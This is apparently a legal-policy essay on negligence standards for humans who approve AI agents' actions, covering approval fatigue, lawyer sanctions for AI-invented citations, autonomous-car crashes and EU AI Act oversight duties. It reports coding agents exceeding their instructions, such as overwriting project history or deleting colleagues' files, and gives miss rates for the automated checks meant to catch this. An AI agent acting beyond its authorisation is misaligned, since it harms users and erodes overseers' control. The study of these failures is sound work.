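For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners said that how closely they examined an agent's work depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, how much time they had and what could go wrong. The researchers warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Courts should be equally careful about treating a series of quick approvals as evidence that someone judged the agent safe each time.

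### When experts follow the agent

People can also go wrong while paying close attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had already malfunctioned in front of them, yet every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route.

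Experts can also be influenced when they are not rushed. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis work through a data set with a coding agent and recommend a policy. Each of four analytical choices had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

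None of these choices was wrong, so the experiment did not measure missed errors. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. These answers are more troubling than the choices themselves for anyone who has to judge an overseer, because an overseer may sincerely but mistakenly testify that they weighed a decision independently.

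### The move to automated approval

Until recently, most agent products relied on people to approve actions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users for approval while the agent was working. They argued that people could not be removed from the process because only users know what they want.

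The two largest American developers of coding agents were already moving the other way. That same month, OpenAI released an automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area that required no approval. The other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer method for four of those seven, and the other three reached a person. Anthropic followed with its new Claude Code default in August, and in October it announced the same change for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans.

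How well such a check works depends on the kind of action it has to catch. The commands in the 1,053-tester study were obviously dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions. In the misses, it usually identified the action as destructive but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

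Independent researchers found far higher miss rates when the user's wishes were unclear. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without telling it to leave other people's files alone. The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. They blocked legitimate actions about as often as illegitimate ones, so the experiment gave no good evidence that they could distinguish them.

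The researchers then put the same recorded actions to the checks again, with a sentence added to the request that stated its limits. The results for Claude Code appear below next to Anthropic's own:

| What the Claude Code check had to judge | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands from the 1,053-tester study | 11% | Not reported |
| 52 real actions that exceeded instructions, and 10,000 routine ones | 17% | 0.4% |
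| Actions recorded by Yang and colleagues, limits unstated | 67% | 42% |
| The same actions, limits stated | 8% | 2% |

Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When each of the three products repeated the 128 software-operations tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an action outside the limits in any of the 384 runs. An overseer who writes clear instructions may therefore prevent more harm than one who reads every prompt.

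The results also show that the user who asked for the clean-up has an advantage over an automated check, because they know whose files they meant, even if they never said so. If they read the prompt and see a colleague's name on the files, they can tell whether they meant to include them. An automated check has to infer this, and another employee assigned to approve the action might have to as well.

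Automated checking gives people fewer cases to review, and a larger share of those cases are dangerous. Suppose that one action in 5,000 is dangerous, and that the check misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. It would block about 21 actions in every 5,000, and about one in 25 blocked actions would be dangerous. Going by Wolfe's experiments, people would probably search these cases more thoroughly.

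But people can still make the wrong decision after a correct warning. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model screened the assistant's actions and sent the user all seven that exceeded the task. Users still approved 46% of them.

### What a careful look is worth

Nobody has a duty to take every possible precaution. The best-known statement of the limit comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about an absent overseer. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank when the man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand wrote that failing to take adequate precautions is negligent if their burden (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) multiplied by the gravity of the resulting loss (L). The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

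Carroll Towing's formula works well if the precaution removes the whole risk. Reading a prompt removes only part of it, so the burden of reading should be weighed against only the loss that reading would prevent.

Suppose that one prompt in 5,000 is dangerous and that approving it costs $50,000. The average expected loss is then $10 a prompt. Habitual approval catches 5% of dangerous prompts, which saves 50 cents. If careful reading costs $1, it has to save at least $1.50 to be worthwhile, so it must catch more than 15%. The table applies the catch rates from the experiments to these assumed figures:

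| Who or what checks the prompt | Dangerous prompts caught | Extra loss prevented per prompt, compared with habitual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Testers in the Anthropic study, on average | 13.6% | $0.86 |
| A reader who just breaks even at $1 a prompt | 15% | $1.00 |
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues | 45% | $4.00 |
| Volunteers with the best display in the same study | 76% | $7.10 |
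| Automated check in the Anthropic study | 89% | $8.40 |

On these assumptions, making people look at every prompt is a good precaution if they perform like Hossain's volunteers, but not if they perform like the testers. The automated check saves $8.40 per prompt before its running cost, which is small for a software classifier.

With the automated check in place, the remaining risk is 11% of the original, or $1.10 a prompt. A person who then reads everything for $1 a prompt would have to catch 91% of what the check missed to justify the cost. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught six of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5%. But if the possible loss is $500,000, the remaining risk is $11 a prompt, and reading is worth the cost if the person catches more than about 9%. This supports Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes themselves.

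The calculation should also include false alarms. An overseer who refuses 14% of harmless prompts will refuse about 700 of them for every dangerous prompt that appears. If each refusal costs $5 in delay, that adds an average of 71 cents per prompt. An automated check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless prompts adds two cents.

Htin doubts that courts can fill in these figures. When a hospital uses AI to find tumours too subtle for a doctor to see, the doctor cannot verify the result by looking harder. Htin writes that the burden of checking "effectively approaches infinity". Without a workable figure, courts may rely on hindsight and infer from the accident itself that somebody should have taken more care.

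The objection is less serious for many commands that agents run. A competent engineer can read a one-line deletion in seconds. But the same engineer may need ten minutes to inspect a long script that the prompt only names, which at $100 an hour costs about $17. A rule to "review each action" doesn't account for this difference. Htin would replace the vague burden with procedures that a court could verify. For example, a company could require staff to open any script before an agent runs it on a live system, and could budget for the time.

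The burden of checking also depends on who calculates it. Spending a dollar to read one prompt sounds trivial, but *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An injured customer's lawyer will ask why the engineer did not spend thirty seconds checking one command. The engineer's lawyer will answthat nobody knew in advance which command would cause the harm, so the engineer would have had to spend thirty seconds on every command.

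Testers caught fewer dangerous actions as they tired, from 17% at the start of a session to 5% after 50 prompts. At the start, a dollar spent on looking at a prompt saves $1.20 more than habitual approval, but after 50 prompts it saves nothing extra. Giving a tired overseer a break or sending them fewer prompts is then a better precaution than telling them to keep looking.

### Usual care and reasonable care

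The experiments and surveys mostly describe what people usually do, but negligence law is concerned with what they ought to do. Hand explained the difference in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing barges of coal up the American east coast when a gale sank the barges. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver, and hardly any tug owners supplied them at the time. The tugs' owners were still held liable. Hand accepted that common practice is often a good guide to reasonable care, but not always, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

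An engineer therefore cannot win simply by proving that everyone clicks through prompts. Many developers told Wu and colleagues that they gave approval without close review, but this is only evidence of common practice. The engineer cannot rely on the 13.6% either, because jurors could decide that the almost nine in ten testers who approved a plainly dangerous command were careless.

But the decision has a limit that favours overseers. Owners could buy working radio receivers, and Hand did not require the crews to sense the approaching storm unaided. It would be reasonable to blame an engineer for switching off an automated check that was free and effective, or for giving an agent access to live data without stating any limits. Blaming them for failing to stay alert through hundreds of harmless prompts is closer to blaming the crews for not sensing the storm themselves.

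Evidence that attentive people miss things does not excuse someone who paid no attention. Mackworth's and Hossain's volunteers were at least looking. The median volunteer with an ordinary prompt took 16 seconds to decide, while the engineer took 1.4 seconds.

The detection rate may still help the engineer defend against a claim for damages. A customer who sues for negligence normally has to prove that reasonable care would probably have prevented the loss. Careful reading would probably have saved the database if attentive readers catch 76% of commands like this one, but probably not if they catch 45%. The outcome could therefore depend on how plainly the prompt displayed the danger, which the engineer did not control.

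## How courts and juries have judged people who checked AI

Judges have penalised many people for failing to check what an AI system produced. Most were lawyers who cited court decisions that a chatbot had invented. Prosecutors and juries have also considered the cases of a few drivers who relied on automated cars, and researchers have asked mock jurors to judge radiologists who used diagnostic software. All of these people were responsible for catching a machine's mistakes, though none of them approved an agent's commands.

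### Contempt and carelessness in England

In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two judges of the High Court of Justice considered two cases of invented citations together. In the first, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had cited five non-existent decisions on behalf of a man who wanted temporary housing from a London council. The council's solicitor could not find the decisions and asked for copies. Forey drafted a reply that supplied none and called the problem "cosmetic errors".

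A lawyer who puts false material before an English court can go to prison for up to two years for contempt, but only if they knew it was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Negligence is not enough. The "no honest belief" test is broader than an actual awareness standard because it can cover a lawyer who cites a case with no idea whether it exists. An earlier judge had found that Forey included the cases "not caring whether they existed or not".

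The judges thought Forey had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and then lied about it in her signed denial. Both would be contempt, and both depended on what she knew. If she had used AI, the contempt was the false denial, not the failure to check. Forey also mentioned that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without recognising them, but her lawyers did not directly argue this and offered no evidence for it.

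The judges found grounds for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them. A short hearing could not easily settle the disputed facts, and a case against Forey alone could not examine how others had trained and supervised her. She was also very junior, and her regulator was going to investigate her. The judges said their decision was not a precedent.

Negligence has other consequences. An English judge can make lawyers pay costs that their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has caused the other side. The earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre that hired her to pay the council £2,000 each. He was sure that her conduct was improper and unreasonable, and said it was also negligent if she had copied text from an AI system without checking it. Both judgments led to referrals to professional regulators, which can act without proof of contempt.

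In the second case, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who was claiming £89.4 million from a bank. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist, and one invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The High Court of Justice took this as a sign that the solicitor had not known the cases were fake, since such a deception "was always going to fail". The court therefore did not find him in contempt, but it called his failure to check "lamentable" and referred him to his regulator.

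The judges cleared a paralegal at the law centre who had passed every query to her supervisor and followed his instructions. They referred the supervisor to his regulator because the council had told him plainly in its letter that the cases did not exist, and he had done too little about it. This reasoning resembles the "had reason to know" test for military superiors, under which a warning creates a duty to investigate.

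### Reasonable inquiry and bad faith in American courts

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as they know "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), five lawyers had signed briefs with invented quotations and citations. Judge Julie Robinson of the US District Court for the District of Kansas asked whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed them. All five lawyers stressed that they had not acted in bad faith, but she held that this was no defence.

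American courts disagree about whether the same test applies when a judge raises the matter on their own initiative. An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. A judge who raises the matter need not offer that chance, so the federal appeals court that covers New York requires a finding of bad faith in such cases. The appeals court for the western states ordinarily requires something close to contempt. Robinson followed the courts in her region, which apply the objective test either way.

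Federal judges also have an inherent power to punish abuse of the court, but they must normally find bad faith to use it. In the best-known citation case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge found bad faith partly in "acts of conscious avoidance", according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. That phrase recalls wilful blindness. The lawyers had also made misleading statements to the court.

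The difference between the tests can shrink in practice. In *Parnell v. Florida Department of Corrections* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit said that a court may use its inherent power against someone who knowingly or recklessly makes a frivolous argument. The judges then criticised the lawyer for a lack of skill and for failing to explain where two non-existent opinions had come from, and ordered him to pay some of the other side's legal fees without expressly finding that he had been reckless. They also had powers under their own rules, so the decision does not prove that incompetence now counts as bad faith. But a rule drafter cannot assume that a strict mental test will protect careless people if judges do not have to say how it was met.

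Lawyers cannot easily excuse themselves by saying they didn't know the risks of AI. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that if ignorance of the risks had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". The court fined the lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. She had first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly.

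Lawyers' statements after someone finds a mistake often matter more than the mistake itself. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) concerned two immigration lawyers whose firm had filed briefs written by unlicensed graduates. Of the two lawyers, only Mike Singh Sethi had signed the briefs. When William Rounds argued the case, he repeatedly told the judges that AI had not been used, then conceded that it was possible. The court found that both lawyers had knowingly or recklessly made false statements. It suspended both from practising before it for six months and, as Vaquill reports, fined each $2,500.

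A lawyer who never checked a citation may not know it is false when they file it. Once a judge or opponent points out the error, the lawyer knows or can find out in minutes. Courts can therefore judge the filing by an objective standard and the later explanation by what the lawyer knew. Similarly, if the engineer approved the 61st prompt without reading the command, an employer could treat that as a lapse, but treat a false claim to have read it as dishonesty.

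These cases are also easier to judge than most disputes about overseers because the lawyer signed the filing. The Ninth Circuit explained that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file, not when they use AI for research. Florida has made the signer's promise more explicit. Since May 2026, the Eleventh Circuit notes, anyone who signs a filing in the state's courts represents that every authority in it exists and is accurately cited. Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's command makes no such promise unless a law or an employer attaches one.

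### When several lawyers sign

In the Kansas case, the judge applied one standard to the whole team but still distinguished between its members. Only Sandeep Seth knew that ChatGPT had supplied some of the research. He had asked it to write as a judge ruling in his client's favour, and had not checked the result. The others had also signed, and each had a personal duty to make a reasonable inquiry, which they could not delegate.

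| Lawyer | Part in the main brief | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Seth | Wrote it with ChatGPT and checked none of the citations | $5,000 fine and removal from the case |
| Joe, the lead lawyer | Did not read it | $3,000 fine and an order to set up checking procedures at his firm |
| Kula, a senior lawyer | Did not read it | $3,000 fine |
| Cooper, the local lawyer | Read it on the day it was due, but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
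| Doell, a junior lawyer | Made small edits, as instructed | No further sanction |

Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026) gives the range of fines as $1,000 to $5,000, so Cooper's was the lowest. Joe and Kula had not opened the brief and knew less about it than Cooper did, but they paid three times as much. Under an actual awareness standard, their ignorance would have protected them.

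Robinson released Doell because Doell's superiors had put him in an "untenable position". He had still broken the rule, since a reasonable inquiry would have exposed the errors, but he had little authority to question a colleague with thirty years' experience. The judge thus held everyone to the same standard of care and considered rank only when choosing the penalty. This avoids setting a separate standard for each level of seniority, though a junior employee may still end up with a public finding against them.

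Other judges have treated similar people differently. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them $3,000. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third was a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. Cooper had also received his drafts on the day they were due and apologised, but he had to pay.

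Workplace policies have had mixed results as a defence. Joe and Kula's firm banned the use of AI, and Robinson replied that a ban without training, enforcement or checking was not enough. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a case in which the court spared a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered the lawyer responsible, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 himself. After learning that his quotations were false, he had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

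Some courts now expect opposing lawyers to catch errors too. *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (Robert, 2026) reports that judges have admonished lawyers for missing fake citations in the other side's filings. In a Mississippi fee dispute, both sides cited invented cases. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the judge removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026 and barred two from the district for two years.

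### What the number of cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains the most widely cited database of court decisions about AI-invented material. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), a separate list by the barrister Lee, had 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September.

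A rising number of decisions in the database does not show that sanctions fail, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Suppose that AI-assisted filings rise from 10,000 to 100,000 a year, while the share that leads to a decision about fake citations falls from 2% to 1%. The number of decisions would rise from 200 to 1,000, even though each filing had become half as likely to lead to one.

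Judges and opponents have also become more suspicious since 2023, so they probably catch a larger share of the fakes. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the public sees only the cases in which someone got caught and a court reported it. More decisions may therefore reflect better enforcement.

Many entries also concern people who cannot face professional discipline because they have no licence to suspend. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Some entries record only a warning, and only 116 of the lawyer entries record a professional sanction.

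None of this shows that sanctions do work. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had received a non-monetary sanction in another case in June 2025, when a magistrate judge found that she had acted recklessly. That mild penalty failed to make her careful. To learn whether sanctions work on lawyers in general, researchers would have to check a random sample of filings each year and compare error rates before and after courts raised the penalties.

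### The backup driver in Tempe

Criminal courts have heard far fewer cases, most of them involving cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. Investigators found that her phone had been streaming a television show. Vasquez said she was listening to it, not watching.

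The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, named the backup driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its backup drivers poorly and doing too little to counter complacency. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not identify her as a pedestrian.

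In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which in Arizona requires only gross negligence. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to a less serious crime than the original charge, but one that requires a higher level of fault. Endangerment requires recklessness, but not proof that she caused a death. Prosecutors and defendants bargain over penalties as well as facts, and no jury decided what Vasquez was aware of. The case is therefore weak evidence about where courts would draw the line between recklessness and negligence.

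It is still plausible that Vasquez was reckless. Someone who looks at a phone while responsible for a moving car has usually chosen to, and drivers know why that is dangerous. Her lapse is therefore easier to trace to a choice than that of an engineer whose attention faded over sixty harmless prompts. If she had been staring at the road in a daze, prosecutors would have had to rely on negligence alone.

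Drivers of consumer cars have faced similar charges. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. As in the Tempe case, there was no trial. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest and received probation in 2023.

### A jury divides the fault for a Tesla crash

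A civil jury can hold both the person and the company responsible. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. He testified that he expected the car to brake if something was in the way.

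McGee settled with the plaintiffs before trial, but the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* still had to assess his share of the fault. In August 2025 it assigned 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla, after finding that the car had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. The jurors valued the harm at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. They added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million.

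In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had announced after the trial that it would appeal.

The two parts of the award depend on different standards of fault. The jury judged McGee, the driver, by ordinary care, so his inattention counted as fault whether or not he thought about the danger. But punitive damages, the company's largest penalty, required something close to recklessness. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its statute defines as conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's safety.

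The verdict also suggests that jurors may hold a maker liable even when the supervisor was distracted. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, and he admitted that he had looked away. The jurors put most of the fault on him but still held the company liable, perhaps because they thought it should have expected drivers to trust the system too much. But one jury's percentages in a case about one car are not a formula for dividing fault between an engineer and the developer of a coding agent.

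### Mock jurors and the radiologist

Real verdicts seldom show which fact persuaded the jury. Researchers can test this with experiments that change one fact and leave the rest alone. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 adults a short account of a lawsuit in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and the patient had suffered harm. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

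The researchers tested versions of the case in which the radiologist used no AI, the AI also missed the abnormality, or the AI flagged it and the radiologist disagreed. Some participants also read either that 1% of the scans the AI passed as normal were abnormal or that half of its warnings were false alarms.

| What participants read | Sided against the radiologist: brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist: cancer |
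|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it, and misses 1% of the time when it reports nothing | 34% | 56% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its warnings are false | 49% | 73% |

Ignoring a correct warning made the radiologist look worse in both cases. The radiologist gained little protection when the AI made the same mistake, since the small differences from the version without AI could be due to chance. A hospital that installs such software may therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk when they overrule it, without reducing the risk much when they agree with it.

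Disclosing the error rates clearly helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, but the effects in the cancer case were smaller and could be due to chance. The participants' reaction to false alarms is also debatable. A high false-alarm rate explains why people come to distrust warnings, but if half of the warnings are correct, a warning means an even chance of a bleed, which is too high to dismiss without a second look.

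Automated checks on coding agents could have much higher false-alarm rates. On the figures assumed earlier, about 24 of every 25 blocked actions would be harmless. An engineer who overrode a block and lost a database would want jurors to know this, but a one-in-25 chance of serious damage is still a good reason to read the command before overriding the block.

How people use the software also affects how jurors judge them. In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after seeing the AI's result, while 53% sided against one who read it both before and after. Both radiologists missed the same bleed. Jurors seem to give credit for visible effort even when it doesn't help the patient.

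An earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), found a similar mixture of motives. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged a doctor who followed it to be more reasonable than one who didn't. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. Participants cared about normal medical practice but also gave the AI's advice some weight.

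Participants judged brief online scenarios, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict how often radiologists would lose real trials. The comparisons between versions are more reliable.

### Hindsight and the choice of test

Every participant in Bernstein's experiments knew that the scan contained an abnormality, but the radiologist did not. Abnormalities are much easier to see when you know where to look. When Muhm and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reviewed earlier X-rays of patients whose lung cancers had appeared in a screening programme, they could see 45 of 50 tumours in the outer lung (*Lung Cancer Detected during a Screening Program Using Four-Month Chest Radiographs*, 1983). Doctors who read those X-rays at the time had not reported cancer.

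Knowing about an accident also changes people's view of which precautions were worth taking. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who decided in advance thought it was worth the money. More than half of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to pay. Telling people to disregard hindsight made no clear difference.

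Hindsight is much less of a problem with invented citations. Anyone who searches for a non-existent case will fail to find it, whether they search before or after the judge complains. The search takes little effort and almost always works. The Ninth Circuit warns that real cases with false descriptions are harder to catch, because readers must study the decision and may disagree about what it means. A destructive command could be easy or hard to catch, depending on whether the prompt shows the deletion or only the name of a script.

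A court could reduce hindsight bias by giving the engineer's 61 prompts to other engineers without telling them that one is dangerous. If most stop at the last prompt, the engineer probably should have stopped too. If most approve it, the jurors' sense that the danger was obvious may come from knowing what happened next. The test would work only if the other engineers had the same workload and were not expecting a trap.

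Courts have mostly used objective tests for costs, fines and damages, and looked for knowledge or recklessness when they considered contempt or punitive damages. The original charge against Vasquez is an important exception, since prosecutors can seek prison for gross negligence when someone dies. Judges have been most willing to apply an objective test where the person had a clear duty and an easy way to perform it. A lawyer can look up every case in a brief before signing it, but an overseer who receives 300 prompts a day may have no comparable way to check them all, and seldom has a rule saying which ones they must read.

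## Dividing the duty to know between the overseer, the employer and the developer

A single standard for everyone can misplace blame. If a court asks only whether the engineer who approved the 61st prompt behaved reasonably, it may never examine the manager who gave one person four agents, or the developer who decided what the prompt would show. Both could have learned things that the engineer had no way to learn. A legislator can set a different standard for each of them, and several existing laws divide responsibility this way.

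### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. That zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person, who takes the blame for a failure they had only limited power to prevent.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make the accident worse, as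 Elish accepts, but a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then cannot cope, the autopilot has not officially malfunctioned, so only the pilot can be considered to have failed. Approval prompts can shift blame to users in the same way. If a developer counts a prompt as working whenever it displays a command and waits for approval, any harm that follows looks like the user's mistake, even if the prompt showed only the name of a script.

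Elish studied how the public assigns blame, mostly in the United States, and did not analyse legal liability. She also says that moral crumple zones do not form around every system. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the overdoses.

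A person in a crumple zone may also deserve some of the blame. In the Tempe crash, Uber had disabled the Volvo's own safety features while its self-driving software was running, and Elish reports that those features would probably have stopped the car in time. That is a reason to investigate Uber, but the backup driver was also streaming a television show. Investigators can use the metaphor as a reminder to look beyond the person closest to the accident, but not to decide how much control someone must have before blame is fair.

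### What an overseer needs before approval counts as control

One way to answer that question is to use the four components of effective oversight that Passi and Singh derive from their fieldwork: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. The table applies them to the engineer.

| Component | What the engineer would need | Who can mostly provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the agent can do and how it fails | Training on which commands can destroy live data | The employer, using the developer's test results |
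| Observation of its steps and assumptions | A prompt that names the database and states what will happen to it | The developer |
| Control over what it may do | The power to keep the agent away from live data | The employer and the developer |
| Timely intervention | Time to read, and a way to stop or undo the action | The employer and the developer |

The fourth component, intervention, depends on the other three. Passi and Singh found that the makers of the agents they observed gave it the most attention, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. They quote OpenAI's assurance to users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control", but that assurance means little without the other three components.

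The evidence for the four components is qualitative. The laboratory team tested agents on prepared tasks and did not watch them continuously. Nobody measured whether having all four components prevents accidents. The components are more useful for deciding whether an overseer had a fair chance to catch the danger than for proving that the overseer would have caught it.

A similar test could apply in court. Marnie Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar who compares Spanish and French law, argues that a signature does not prove control. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), effective control requires access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it and the power to intervene. The possibility of contradicting the system adds to Passi and Singh's list, because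 an engineer whose manager punishes anyone who slows the work can click "deny" but may not feel free to.

Silva Urdaneta also asks whether the overseer used the control they had, and adds two limits that protect companies. First, poor oversight creates liability only if it contributed to the harm, although courts may sometimes compensate a victim for a lost chance of avoiding it. Suppose a clearer prompt would have raised the engineer's chance of stopping the deletion from 45% to 76%. On the simplest calculation, the customer lost a 31% chance of keeping the database, worth $124,000 of the $400,000 loss. Second, responsibility does not pass automatically to the employer or developer when the overseer lacked control. A court must still find out who controlled the conditions that mattered.

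### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty between developers, which it calls providers, and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

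These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records final approval of the delay on 29 June 2026. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, delays the duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their designs change significantly.

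The same regulation revised employers' duty to teach staff about AI, a duty that covers a much wider range of systems. Employers must support their staff's learning but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An employer could therefore comply even if the person approving an agent's commands understood very little.

An agent that tidies a software company's databases would probably not count as high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 would not bind the engineer's employer. The articles could still influence a negligence claim. Silva Urdaneta treats them as possible evidence of what reasonable care requires, but does not treat every breach as a ground for compensation.

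Article 26 also sets knowledge standards for companies. A deployer that has "reason to consider" that using a system as instructed may create a serious enough risk must suspend it. This resembles the "had reason to know" test for military superiors, since a warning in the company's possession may be enough. But the duty to report a serious incident begins only when the deployer has "identified" one, which is closer to actual awareness. A company that does not investigate accidents might therefore postpone its duty to report while already breaching its duty to suspend.

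### Can a law require people to be aware of their own bias?

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that authorities can easily enforce this requirement.

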